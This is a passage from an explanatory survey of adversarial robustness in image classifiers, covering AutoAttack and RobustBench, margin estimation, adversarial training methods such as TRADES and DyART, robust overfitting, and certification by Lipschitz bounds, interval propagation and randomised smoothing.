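Like white-box attacks, these attacks give an upper limit on the margin. They can also find boundary crossings where the gradient is useless, since they never calculate it.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

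By 2020 PGD was the most popular test of robustness, but its results depended heavily on how the tester set it up. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, identified two main ways PGD overstates robustness.

One weakness of the standard PGD attack is its fixed step size. A large step overshoots, and a very small one makes slow progress. The loss also often levels off after a few steps, so more steps may not strengthen the attack. Auto-PGD starts with a step of twice the perturbation budget. At set checkpoints, it halves the step if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. It then resumes from the best point found so far.

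The cross-entropy loss can also weaken an attack. When a model assigns almost all the probability to the right class, the gradient of this loss is almost zero, and the computer may round it to exactly zero. Multiplying every score by 100 can cause this without moving the boundary, since the same class stays on top for every input. With two classes and a score gap of 1, it raises the top class's probability from 73% to within 10⁻⁴³ of 1. Croce and Hein's alternative loss divides the gap between the right class and its best rival by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, so the multiplication cancels out. On one CIFAR-10 model with a clean accuracy of 81.3%, accuracy under Auto-PGD was 79.7% with cross-entropy and 41.2% with the new loss.

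AutoAttack combines these two versions with two older attacks, and Croce and Hein fixed all the settings so that testers have nothing to tune:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, run once for 100 steps.
- Auto-PGD with the new loss, aimed in turn at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that crosses the boundary, as DeepFool does, and is also aimed at nine classes.
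- Square Attack, a random search that uses the model's scores but no gradients, with 5,000 queries.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. In the ten-image example, one attack might miss the crossings at 6 and 7 while another misses those at 2 and 7. With either attack alone, 60% of the images would count as robust. Together the two attacks miss only the crossing at 7, so the figure falls to 50%.

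The same thing happens with real models. On one CIFAR-10 defence, FAB didn't fool the model on any image, but Square Attack reduced accuracy from 79.3% to 20.4%. The four attacks together reduced it to 18.5%. The defence's own paper had reported 52.4% accuracy under attack.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models that give the same answer each time. Robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported for 48 of them, and within 0.03 percentage points of the reported figure for the other. The reduction exceeded 10 points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. The measured accuracies are still upper limits, because a stronger attack could lower them further, and Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences.

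RobustBench, a public leaderboard launched in 2020, uses AutoAttack as its common test. *VanillaBench* (2026) calls RobustBench the most widely used standardised benchmark in the field. RobustBench fixes the dataset, distance measure and budget, such as CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Eligible models must have gradients that are not generally zero, give the same output for the same input, and run no optimisation while classifying. These rules exclude many defences on which a fixed set of attacks is likely to fail, so the leaderboard provides little information about systems that clean or randomise their inputs at run time. If someone finds an attack that reduces a listed model's accuracy more than AutoAttack does, the leaderboard can show the lower figure. *VanillaBench* also points out that RobustBench lists only robust models, so readers can't see how much clean accuracy each one lost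 compared with an ordinary network.

### Comparing the attacks

Robust accuracy at one budget measures how many images withstand an attack, but not by how much. In the ten-image example, the images with margins of 9 and 20 both count as robust at 8/255. A curve of robust accuracy against the budget shows the difference, falling from 90% with no attack to 60% at 5/255, 40% at 8/255, 20% at 11/255 and zero at 20/255.

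Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, used the area under this curve to rank attacks. For the ten images, the area is the average margin, with the misclassified image counted as zero, or 71/10 = 7.1. If an attack finds the two difficult crossings at 10 and 13 instead of 6 and 7, the area under its curve is 8.1. An attack that never succeeded would leave accuracy at 90% up to 20/255, giving an area of 18. The attack with an area of 8.1 therefore achieves (18 − 8.1)/(18 − 7.1), or 91%, of the possible reduction in area.

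Cinà and colleagues calculated this score for 102 implementations of 20 attacks on nine image classifiers, and allowed each attack 2,000 passes through the network per image. For ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, the targeted version of Auto-PGD scored 97.6%, FGSM 62.9% and DeepFool 46.8%. DeepFool stops at the first crossing it finds and used only a fraction of the 2,000 passes, while the best attacks searched further for a nearer crossing.

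Nobody knows the true margins for real networks, so Cinà and colleagues scored each attack against the smallest change that any of their attacks had found for each image. No attack scored 100%, which supports combining several of them. Even a score of 100% wouldn't guarantee the true margins, because a closer crossing that every attack missed wouldn't affect the scores.

They also found that the name of an attack doesn't determine its strength. In ℓ∞ tests on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Auto-PGD scored 97% in one software library and 39.1% in its original code, which used the cross-entropy loss. In an ℓ1 test on CIFAR-10, where distance is the sum of all the changes, the original code scored 90.9%. The version in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which DARPA's GARD programme helped to develop, scored about 26%. That version restarted the attack five times by default and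 used up its allowance before it could try smaller budgets. Two testers could therefore run "Auto-PGD" on the same model and report very different robustness.

### Estimating the margin without an attack

Strong attacks are slow. With the settings above, AutoAttack takes 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 further queries on an image that resists all of its attacks. Several researchers have looked for a number that is faster to compute and could be used in place of the margin.

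The CLEVER score, proposed in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018), estimates the lower limit. It divides the gap between the top two scores by the Lipschitz constant L, the smoothness measure Bubeck and Sellke used. L is hard to find, so CLEVER samples random points around the input, measures the length of the gradient at each, and uses the statistics of extreme values to estimate the largest gradient in the neighbourhood. With a gap of 8 and an estimate of 5, it gives a margin of 1.6. If the sampling missed a small region where the gradient is 10, the guaranteed margin is only 0.8.

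Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, constructed a case in which the estimate fails completely. He put a step in front of a fragile network that rounds each input value up to the next of 255 levels. The network works much as before, because digital images have about that many brightness levels. But its output now changes only in jumps, and the gradient between them is zero. CLEVER's random samples almost certainly all land where the gradient is zero, so its robustness estimate is extremely high even though the network is fragile.

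Goodfellow concluded that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound." CLEVER's theory excludes functions that jump, but he noted that very steep ramps in place of the jumps would satisfy the theory, and the sampling would still miss them. Ordinary rounding errors can unintentionally have a similar effect, and CLEVER gives no warning when this happens.

*On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) replied that CLEVER uses raw scores instead of probabilities, which avoids one common source of vanishing gradients, and that a large random sample will probably reach beyond any small flat area. It accepted that rounding steps remained a concern. Using raw scores and a large sample makes accidental failure less likely, but a high CLEVER score still doesn't guarantee a wide margin.

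A simpler method uses only the score gap, which a model produces every time it classifies an input. The gap isn't a distance, because it shrinks at different rates for different inputs. An input with a gap of 8 that shrinks by 10 per unit is 0.8 units from the boundary, while an input with a gap of 3 that shrinks by 2 per unit is 1.5 units away. The gap is still useful if it ranks inputs correctly by distance to the boundary. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) named this property margin consistency in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*.

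They tested the score gap on 32 adversarially trained models, using FAB to estimate the margins of 10,000 test images. They measured agreement with Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of image pairs that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The correlation was between 0.68 and 0.85 for 30 of the models, so the score gap ordered roughly 84% to 93% of pairs correctly. For the other two models, the correlation was only 0.28 and 0.43. One of those two had the third-highest robust accuracy of the 19 CIFAR-10 models, so good robustness doesn't ensure that the score gap is informative.

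A user could set a threshold on the gap and treat every image below it as vulnerable. A threshold that caught 95% of the images vulnerable at 8/255 also flagged 12% to 33% of the safe images in the 30 consistent models and more than 80% in the other two. For those two, Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small extra network to predict the margin from the model's internal features, which raised the correlations to 0.57 and 0.62.

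The method is best suited to choosing which inputs to examine with a full attack or a proof. It inherits any error in FAB's estimates, and it requires first running an attack on a sample of images to check that the model is consistent. It also hasn't been tested against an attacker who is trying to defeat it. The altered images in the study had small gaps, as expected for images just across the boundary. An attacker who pushes an input deep into the wrong region, as Biggio and colleagues' attacker did with PDF files, might produce a large gap.

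Boundary thickness, which Yang and colleagues proposed in 2020, measures how abruptly a model changes from one answer to another. They draw a straight line from an input to one on the other side of the boundary, often an attacked copy of the same input. The thickness is the length of the part of the line where the difference between the two classes' probabilities falls within a chosen range, such as 0 to 0.75. They reported that models with thicker boundaries tend to be more robust.

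Thickness can change even when the boundary doesn't move. For the linear classifier above, the difference in probability reaches 0.75 at a distance of 0.39 from the boundary. Multiplying all the scores by ten reduces that distance to 0.039, but the point (3, 1) is still 1.6 units from the boundary. Thickness may help explain why one training method works better than another, but it gives neither an upper nor a lower limit on the margin.

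### Random changes

Some users worry more about noise, such as interference in a camera, than about attackers. For them, the proportion of nearby inputs that cause errors may matter more than the distance to the nearest such input. Probabilistic robustness is the probability that the model still answers correctly after a random change drawn from a stated distribution.

*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 training methods on this measure, using 229 models. The table gives its results for three versions of the same network on CIFAR-10. The random changes are uniform noise of up to 0.03 per pixel value, slightly under 8/255.

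| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Still correct under random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 0% | 97.64% |
| With random noise added | 94.17% | 0% | 99.12% |
| With PGD attacks | 83.83% | 46.34% | 99.63% |

The ordinary network withstands almost all random changes but no deliberate ones, as expected from Fawzi and colleagues' comparison of noise with attacks. Training on noise more than halves the remaining noise errors but does not help against AutoAttack. A high probabilistic score is therefore not evidence of a wide margin.

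The last column also makes the network trained on attacks look better than it is, because it includes only images that the model classified correctly before the noise was added. Over all test images, the ordinary network is right about 93% of the time under this noise and the attack-trained one about 84%, because the attack-trained network makes more mistakes even without noise. The order reverses when the noise is stronger. At 0.12 per pixel value, the ordinary network keeps only 47% of its correct answers and the attack-trained one keeps 95%.

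Zhang and colleagues found that training on attacks generally improved both kinds of robustness, and they cautiously suggested that there may be little practical need for separate methods aimed at random changes. Their results also depend on the kind of noise. At a nominal size of 0.12, the ordinary network's result is 47% under uniform noise but 31% under Gaussian noise, which follows a bell curve. A probabilistic score can support a claim about a particular sensor only if the random changes in the test resemble that sensor's errors.

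## Can training move the boundary away from the data?

Ordinary training corrects a network when it misclassifies a training image, but puts little pressure on the boundary to keep its distance from images the network already gets right. Adversarial training attacks the network while it learns and corrects the errors that the attack finds. Goodfellow and colleagues tried a version of this in 2014. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set out the form now in general use, which is a single problem with two levels:

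min_θ E[ max_{δ∈S} L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

In this formula, θ is the network's weights, x is an image with the label y, δ is the attacker's change, S is the set of all changes within the budget, L is the loss, and E is the average over the data. The inner max is a search for the change that makes the network most wrong about each image. The outer min is a search for the weights that make this worst loss as small as possible on average.

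### One step of adversarial training

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8/255. Each training step takes a small batch of images and moves each one to a random point within the budget. With the weights fixed, the algorithm takes seven PGD steps of 2/255 to raise the loss. It then keeps the altered images and their original labels fixed and adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss on those images. When an image comes up again, the algorithm computes a new attack because the boundary has moved.

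One step of adversarial training can be worked out by hand for the linear classifier 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5. The class A point (2, 0) has an ℓ∞ margin of 0.14. With a budget of 0.5, the inner step lowers both coordinates by 0.5, to (1.5, −0.5), where the score is −2.5 and the classifier gives class A a probability of 8%. With a step size of 1, which is far larger than usual, the outer step multiplies the altered point by 0.92 (one minus that probability), adds the result to the weights (3, 4), and adds 0.92 to the constant. The new score is about 4.39x₁ + 3.54x₂ − 4.08, and the margin of (2, 0) is now 0.59, which is more than the budget.

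An ordinary training step on the unaltered point would have widened the margin to only 0.31. The classifier already assigned a probability of 73% to the correct class for that point, so there was less to correct.

Changing the weights can change which alteration is worst, so it isn't obvious that the outer step can treat the altered image as fixed. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, allows this for smooth functions if the inner step finds the true maximum. Neural networks aren't perfectly smooth, and PGD finds only an approximate maximum, but Mądry and colleagues found that the loss under attack still fell steadily during training.

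The attack used in training has to be strong. When Mądry and colleagues trained a network with the single-step FGSM attack at a large budget, it learned to handle the narrow set of images that FGSM produces, but PGD still defeated it. To check whether PGD was missing more damaging images, they restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at different altered images, but the losses were almost the same. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find much worse. This has held up fairly well for adversarially trained networks. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) reported that accuracy was only about one percentage point higher under a 40-step version of PGD than under AutoAttack.

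The network also has to be large. A straight line may separate two groups of points, but a boundary that also has to avoid a square around every point may need many bends. In Mądry and colleagues' experiments, small networks trained against PGD gave the same answer for every image, although ordinary training made them accurate. Larger networks did better, in line with the law Bubeck and Sellke later derived.

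Their best CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. The same design reached 95.2% on clean images with ordinary training. On handwritten digits, where the attack could change each pixel by much more (up to 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1), accuracy was 98.8% on clean images and 89.3% under the strongest attack they tried.

### TRADES: a separate term for the boundary

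A network can fail under attack because it misclassified the image to begin with or because the image was too close to the boundary. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, separated these cases:

robust error = ordinary error + boundary error.

Boundary error is the share of images that the model classifies correctly but that lie closer to the decision boundary than the attack budget. Of the ten images used earlier to illustrate margins, the model misclassifies one before any attack, and five others have margins below 8/255. The robust error is therefore 10% + 50% = 60%.

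Their training method, TRADES, gives each part its own term in the loss:

L(f(x), y) + β · max L(f(x), f(x′)).

The term L(f(x), y) compares the network's output for the clean image with the label, as in ordinary training. The other term compares the output for the clean image with the output for x′, the altered image whose output differs most from it, without using the label. Lowering this term pushes the boundary away from x. The attack that finds x′ can't start at x, where the two outputs are identical and the gradient is zero, so TRADES first adds a little random noise to x.

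β sets the weight of the boundary term. In one series of CIFAR-10 runs, raising β from 0.1 to 5 increased accuracy under PGD from 26.5% to 50.6%, while clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 81.7%. With a larger network and β = 6, TRADES reached 84.9% on clean images and 56.4% under PGD with 1,000 steps. In the same comparison, Mądry and colleagues' network reached 47.0% under PGD with only 20 steps. TRADES also won a 2018 competition with about 2,000 submissions, in which attackers saw only the models' answers. The average change needed to fool it was 11% larger than for the runner-up.

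### MMA: a separate budget for each image

Both methods described so far use the same budget for every image. Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018) argued in *MMA Training* that images differ in how much change they can tolerate. A budget that is too small adds little robustness, and one that is too large reduces accuracy.

Max-Margin Adversarial (MMA) training, developed by Ding and colleagues, tries to widen each image's margin directly. It is hard to calculate how a margin depends on the weights because the nearest boundary point moves when the weights change. Ding and colleagues proved that training can avoid this calculation, because a suitably small step that lowers the loss at the current nearest boundary point also widens the margin.

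For each correctly classified image, the algorithm runs PGD with a starting budget to find a promising direction, then uses bisection along that direction to locate the decision boundary. It trains on the image at the boundary, with the original label, so the effective budget grows with the image's margin. It skips images whose margin has reached a chosen maximum and trains on misclassified images in the ordinary way.

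Ding and colleagues reported that MMA matched the best networks trained with a carefully chosen fixed budget. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023) later found much less favourable results for MMA under AutoAttack. In *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, they trained the same network on CIFAR-10 with each method, including their own, DyART (last row).

| Training method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, 4/255 | AutoAttack, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 16/255 |
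|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 85.65% | 71.24% | 53.20% | 16.12% |
| TRADES | 82.92% | 70.68% | 54.28% | 21.59% |
| MMA | 83.22% | 64.42% | 44.02% | 13.78% |
| DyART | 85.55% | 71.73% | 54.69% | 20.79% |

MMA did worse than plain adversarial training at every budget tested, including the large ones, where wide margins should help most. This may be because its objective is the average margin. Widening a margin from 10/255 to 11/255 counts as much as widening one from 1/255 to 2/255, even though an image with a margin of 2/255 is still almost unprotected.

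### DyART: how fast the boundary moves

Xu and colleagues wanted to know whether adversarial training really moves the boundary away from each image. They defined the boundary's speed relative to an image as the rate at which the image's margin changes during training:

speed = ∇_θ φ(x̂) · θ′ / ‖∇ₓ φ(x̂)‖.

Here φ is the gap between the score for the right class and the highest other score, x̂ is the nearest boundary point, and θ′ is the direction and rate of change of the weights. The numerator is how quickly training raises the gap at x̂, and the denominator is how steeply the gap changes with the input. If an update raises the gap at x̂ by 0.7, and the gap changes by 7 per unit of movement in the input, the boundary moves away from the data by about 0.1.

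They measured this speed on two partly trained CIFAR-10 networks. One had ordinary training and no robustness, and the other had adversarial training and was right 42% of the time under PGD. Each then took a single step of adversarial training on one batch. Among the correctly classified images in that batch with margins below 8/255, the boundary moved closer to 28.8% in one network and 29.4% in the other, making those images easier to attack.

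In the linear example, the step that widened the margin of (2, 0) to 0.59 moved the line towards class B, so the margin of a class B point at (0.5, 0) would have fallen from 0.50 to 0.24.

Dynamics-Aware Robust Training (DyART) assigns each image a loss that falls as its margin grows, but more and more slowly. Widening a narrow margin therefore reduces the total loss more than widening a wide one by the same amount, and margins above 16/255 add nothing to the loss. Finding the nearest boundary with every other class would be too slow, so DyART blends the competing scores into one smooth function. The resulting "soft" boundary is never farther from the image than the real one, so the real margin is always at least as wide as the soft margin.

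In the network with ordinary training, the boundary approached 15.3% of the most vulnerable images with DyART, down from 29.2%. But as the table shows, robust accuracy at 8/255 was only 1.5 points higher with DyART than with plain adversarial training and 0.4 points higher than with TRADES, and TRADES did better at 16/255. Preventing about half of the harmful movement in a single step came with only a small gain at the end of training, so such movement seems either to matter little or to be mostly undone by later steps.

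### Robust overfitting

Practitioners usually train ordinary networks for as long as they can, because accuracy on new images tends to improve or at least hold steady. With adversarial training, continuing too long can make a network worse on new images that have been attacked. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment and tracked the error on attacked test images throughout training. The error fell to 43.2% just after the first planned reduction in the size of the training steps, then rose to 51.4% by the end, even though the network kept improving on attacked training images.

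Rice and colleagues named this robust overfitting and found it on four image collections. On ImageNet, at 4/255, the error rose from a low of 62.7% to 85.5% by the end of training. Training was still moving the boundary away from the training images, but the new position worked less well for images the network hadn't seen.

The simplest remedy is to stop early. Plain PGD training stopped at its best point had an error of 43.2%, and the published figure for TRADES was 43.4%. When Rice and colleagues let TRADES run to the end, its error rose to 50.6%. So most of the lead that TRADES had shown over Mądry and colleagues' network came from when training stopped, not from the separate boundary term. Xu and colleagues' table supports this, because they stopped every method early and found TRADES only 1.1 points ahead at 8/255. (Rice and colleagues chose the stopping point by looking at the test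 images, which makes their lowest errors slightly optimistic. Xu and colleagues used a separate set of images.)

Rice and colleagues also tried penalizing large weights, blanking out part of each training image, and blending pairs of images. None of these alone beat early stopping, and making the network larger did not prevent the overfitting. Only adding unlabelled images produced networks more robust than early stopping did, though results varied widely from one point in training to the next. The benefit of extra data fits Schmidt and colleagues' theorem that learning a wide margin can take far more data than learning to classify correctly.

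### Generated data

Collecting more training images by hand is slow, but an image generator trained to imitate CIFAR-10 can produce millions. When Xu and colleagues added generated images to DyART's training data, its accuracy under AutoAttack at a perturbation budget of 8/255 rose from 54.69% to 63.89%, and its clean accuracy rose from 85.55% to 93.69%. The 9.2-point gain in accuracy under attack is about six times the largest difference between DyART, TRADES and plain adversarial training at that budget.

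Bartoldson and colleagues studied how far more data, larger networks and better generated images could go together. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated images. The images came from seven versions of the generators, and the researchers rated the quality of each version with FID, a statistical measure of how far generated images differ from real ones. A perfect generator would score 0, and theirs scored between 1.65 and 35.54. They then fitted the formula

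loss = A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ + E,

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. A larger network reduces the first term and more images reduce the second. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited images. B and E both depend on the quality of the images, so a poor generator limits robustness however many images it produces.

According to the formula, the network and the dataset should grow at about the same rate when the images are good. By that standard, the network that held the previous record was too large for its dataset. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a network less than a third as large on more images, and accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 70.69% to 71.59%. Another of their networks, trained only on generated images, reached 71.7% on real ones.

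### The CIFAR-10 record and the predicted ceiling

Bartoldson and colleagues trained their largest run on 500 million samples and set a record of 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, with a clean accuracy of 93.68%. They report the two best earlier results as 70.69%, by Wang and colleagues, and 71.07%, by Peng and colleagues, who modified the design of Wang's network. The table lists these results alongside those of the earlier models, all with an ℓ∞ budget of about 8/255.

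| Year | Model | Accuracy under attack | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | PGD adversarial training | 45.8% | PGD, 20 steps |
| 2019 | TRADES | 56.4% | PGD, 1,000 steps |
| 2023 | Wang's network, with generated data | 70.69% | AutoAttack |
| 2023 | Peng's modified network | 71.07% | AutoAttack |
| 2024 | Bartoldson's largest network | 73.71% | AutoAttack |

The 2017 and 2019 figures would be somewhat lower under AutoAttack, so the table slightly understates the progress. But under attack, the 2024 network still misclassified more than a quarter of the images in a collection that ordinary networks classify almost perfectly without an attack.

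The fitted formula predicts that further gains will be slow and level off near 90%, even with perfect generated images and unlimited computation. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that getting close to that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times what their record run used. That would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time. The estimate extrapolates very far beyond the data and covers only one family of networks trained with TRADES. A better training method could follow a different curve.

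To find out what caused the ceiling, the researchers examined the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network got wrong. Three members of the team and GPT-4 classified these images. If we assume that people would get the other 7,371 images right, average human accuracy on the full attacked set is 90.46%, very close to the predicted ceiling.

The researchers counted 727 of the altered pictures as invalid because they no longer matched their labels. Most of these had become too ambiguous to recognise, but for 39% of them, a majority of the human judges gave the same wrong answer as the network. One picture labelled "horse", for example, no longer looked like a horse to the judges. An adversarial example must keep its true class, so these pictures shouldn't count as the network's errors. Leaving them out raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

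Once training has moved the boundary away from the photographs, an attack may have to change what a picture shows to cross it. This agrees with Gaziv and colleagues' finding that changes made with adversarially trained networks also influence people. A budget of 8/255 is sometimes large enough to change the true class of a blurry image 32 pixels wide.

The human figure is rough, however. It comes from only three judges, all from the team that trained the network. They misclassified about a tenth of the same pictures before any attack, so the attack isn't responsible for all of their errors. The attack was also aimed at the network, and one aimed at people might lower human accuracy further.

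### ImageNet

ImageNet has larger photographs and 1,000 classes, and the usual budget is 4/255. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists results for 21 robust models on the same 1,000 test photographs. Of the 17 models taken from the RobustBench leaderboard for comparison, the only one from 2020 keeps 40.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, and the best from 2022, 2023 and 2024 keep 49.6%, 60.5% and 61.4%. Over the same period, the leading models changed from older convolutional networks, which combine neighbouring pixels step by step, to transformers and redesigned convolutional networks.

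The highest figure in the list is 62.3%, for a transformer called Swin-L, one of the other four models. Its clean accuracy is 79.7%. With 1,000 photographs, chance can easily shift a result by one or two points, so the ranking at the top is uncertain. The researchers chose the 17 models from the February 2025 leaderboard and left out three that other teams had built on models in the study, so the list may not include the best model even at that date.

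### Do robust models sort images as people do?

Reznik and colleagues mainly aimed to compare the models' boundaries with human ones. They used four robust ImageNet models, two convolutional networks and two transformers, and created images to which two models confidently assigned different classes. An evolutionary search adjusted the inputs of an image generator until, for example, one model classified the image as a race car and the other as a lion. The search used only the models' outputs, so masked gradients could not affect it. It worked with eight classes and every pair of models and produced 1,008 images.

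Sixty people then judged the images, ten per image. They chose between the two classes the models had given and stated how certain they were. The models matched the human choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, no better than chance. Each person's answer matched the majority choice of the other participants about 86% of the time, so the images weren't meaningless to people. Even on images where all ten people agreed, the models stayed near 50%.

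The four models' scores have to average about 50% whatever people choose, because each picture puts two models on opposite sides and every human answer agrees with exactly one of them. No model stood out, which is the informative result. When Reznik and colleagues simulated one of the four sharing people's boundaries, that model scored between 85% and 88%, far above any of the real models.

The other 17 models give a fairer measure of the gap, because the search had not used them to make the pictures. On average, they agreed with an individual person 67.3% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Two of these models agreed with each other 67.2% of the time, about as often as a model agreed with a person. The more robust of the 17 models were not detectably closer to people.

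The study included no ordinary networks, so it can't show whether adversarial training moved the boundaries closer to human ones. An earlier experiment by Golan and colleagues (2020) suggests that such training does this to some extent. When they made small images that a robust and an ordinary network classified differently, people tended to agree with the robust one.

A model can have both a wide margin and a human-like boundary, but training for a wide margin doesn't ensure a human-like boundary. Adversarial training at 4/255 controls a model's answers only in a small neighbourhood around each training photograph. The search could leave those neighbourhoods, and outside them the training objective doesn't directly determine where the boundary runs.

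## Can a safe distance be proved?

Adversarial training can widen a network's margins, but attacking the trained network gives only an upper limit on them. To rule out every attack within a given distance, a defender needs a proven lower limit, called a certified radius. No change to the input within this radius can alter the model's answer. Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and whose certified radius is at least that large.

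For a linear classifier, a short formula gives the exact margin, so every input can be certified. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, point out that this doesn't make such a classifier robust, because its margins may be tiny. A network may also be hard to fool without anyone being able to prove it. Researchers mostly certify neural networks by limiting how fast the scores can change, by tracking whole sets of inputs through the network, or by taking a vote among the network's predictions on noisy copies of the input.

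### Limiting how fast the scores change

Suppose that we know a network's Lipschitz constant L, with changes in the input and in the whole list of scores both measured by their ℓ2 length. The certified ℓ2 radius is then

R = (highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 · L).

The √2 appears because an attacker closes the gap fastest by lowering the top score and raising the runner-up by the same amount. If the score vector moves a distance of 1, each of the two scores can change by 1/√2 ≈ 0.71, so the gap can shrink by up to 1.41. With L = 1 and a gap of 1, the certified radius is therefore 0.71.

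The gap is easy to compute, but L is hard to find. For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix, the constant is the most the matrix can stretch any input. Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives an upper limit for the network, but it can be far too high. Suppose one layer triples x₁ and divides x₂ by three, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. The product is 9, which makes the certified radius a ninth of what the true constant would give.

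Designers avoid this by building networks from layers that never stretch their input. They usually choose matrices that preserve length, as a rotation does, and keep them that way throughout training. They also train the network to widen the gap, because a network with L = 1 but tiny gaps can certify only tiny radii. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. The ordinary network's gap of 10.2 fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. In the network with L = 1, the gap shrank slowly enough to certify a radius of 0.24.

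Most of these networks have been small, with at most 32 million parameters. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained versions with one and two billion parameters. They proved that, if pixels pushed off one edge of an image re-enter at the opposite edge, a convolution on a single channel can preserve all distances only if it just shifts the image, possibly reversing its sign. So they dropped convolutions, shifted some of the network's internal values by one position in each layer, and mixed them with length-preserving matrices.

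LipNeXt also leaves out attention, the operation transformers use to relate the parts of an input to one another. Standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### Passing boxes of inputs through the network

An ℓ∞ budget describes a box of inputs in which each pixel value can lie between x − ε and x + ε. Interval bound propagation calculates, layer by layer, the lowest and highest value that each unit can take for any input in the box. If the lowest possible score for the right class exceeds the highest possible score for every other class, no attack within the budget can succeed.

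The intervals are often too wide to prove this. Suppose a network has one input x, between −1 and 1, and two units, a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, −x). The gap between the right class and its rival is 1.5 − a − b. Each unit ranges from 0 to 1, so the interval calculation allows a gap as low as −0.5, and the proof fails. But a and b can't both be above 0, because x can't be positive and negative at once. Their sum therefore never exceeds 1, and the true gap is at least 0.5.

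Branch and bound solves this by splitting the box at x = 0. Where x is positive or zero, b is zero, and where x is negative, a is zero. In both halves the gap is at least 0.5, so the whole box is safe.

The search can take so much computation because it may need to split on every unit that could be switched on or off within the box. With n such units, there can be up to 2ⁿ cases, so thirty units can produce more than a billion. Good bounds eliminate most cases early, but Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that the problem is NP-complete for networks built from units like a and b. No known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

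The program α,β-CROWN reduces the number of splits by bounding each unit with straight lines that depend on the input, instead of fixed numbers. In the example, a is never more than (1 + x)/2 and b is never more than (1 − x)/2. When the program adds these limits, x cancels out, leaving a + b ≤ 1. The gap is therefore at least 0.5, and no split is needed. In a larger network these bounds are not exact, so the program tightens them by gradient ascent, splits where they are still too loose, and uses each split to tighten them further.

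α,β-CROWN came first among the 13 tools ranked in the 2026 edition of an annual competition, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. A tool earns 10 points for a proof or a valid counterexample and nothing for running out of time, and it loses 150 points for a wrong answer. Whoever proposes a set of problems can allow at most six hours for all of them, which means 3.6 minutes each for 100 images. The previous edition had eight teams and 25 sets of problems, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The organisers score each tool relative to the best one on each set, so first place doesn't tell us how much of a large network's behaviour anyone can verify.

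The networks in verification research are still small. *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026), for example, lists CIFAR-10 test networks with about 0.4 million and 1.05 million parameters. By comparison, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with up to 316 million parameters in their work on adversarial training.

Large networks are hard to verify, and so are adversarially trained ones, even when they resist attacks well. Certified training makes verification easier by lowering the worst loss that the interval bounds allow, but it usually reduces accuracy on clean inputs somewhat. Surprisingly, training with crude intervals gives better results than training with tighter straight-line bounds. This is because the tighter bounds make the training objective discontinuous and harder to optimise, according to earlier work cited in *Improving Certified Robustness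 via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026).

Melis and colleagues combine the two kinds of training. Their network learns to give the same outputs on attacked images as an adversarially trained "teacher" gives on clean ones, while a second term in the loss keeps the intervals from growing too wide. Copying the teacher's outputs produced up to 5.4 points more certified accuracy than copying its internal features.

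### A majority vote under noise

Randomised smoothing requires no analysis of the network's interior. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any classifier and make many copies of the input, adding random Gaussian noise to every pixel value. The classifier labels each copy, and the system answers with the most common label. If a noisy copy gets that label with probability p, the majority answer stays the same for every change with an ℓ2 length below

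R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

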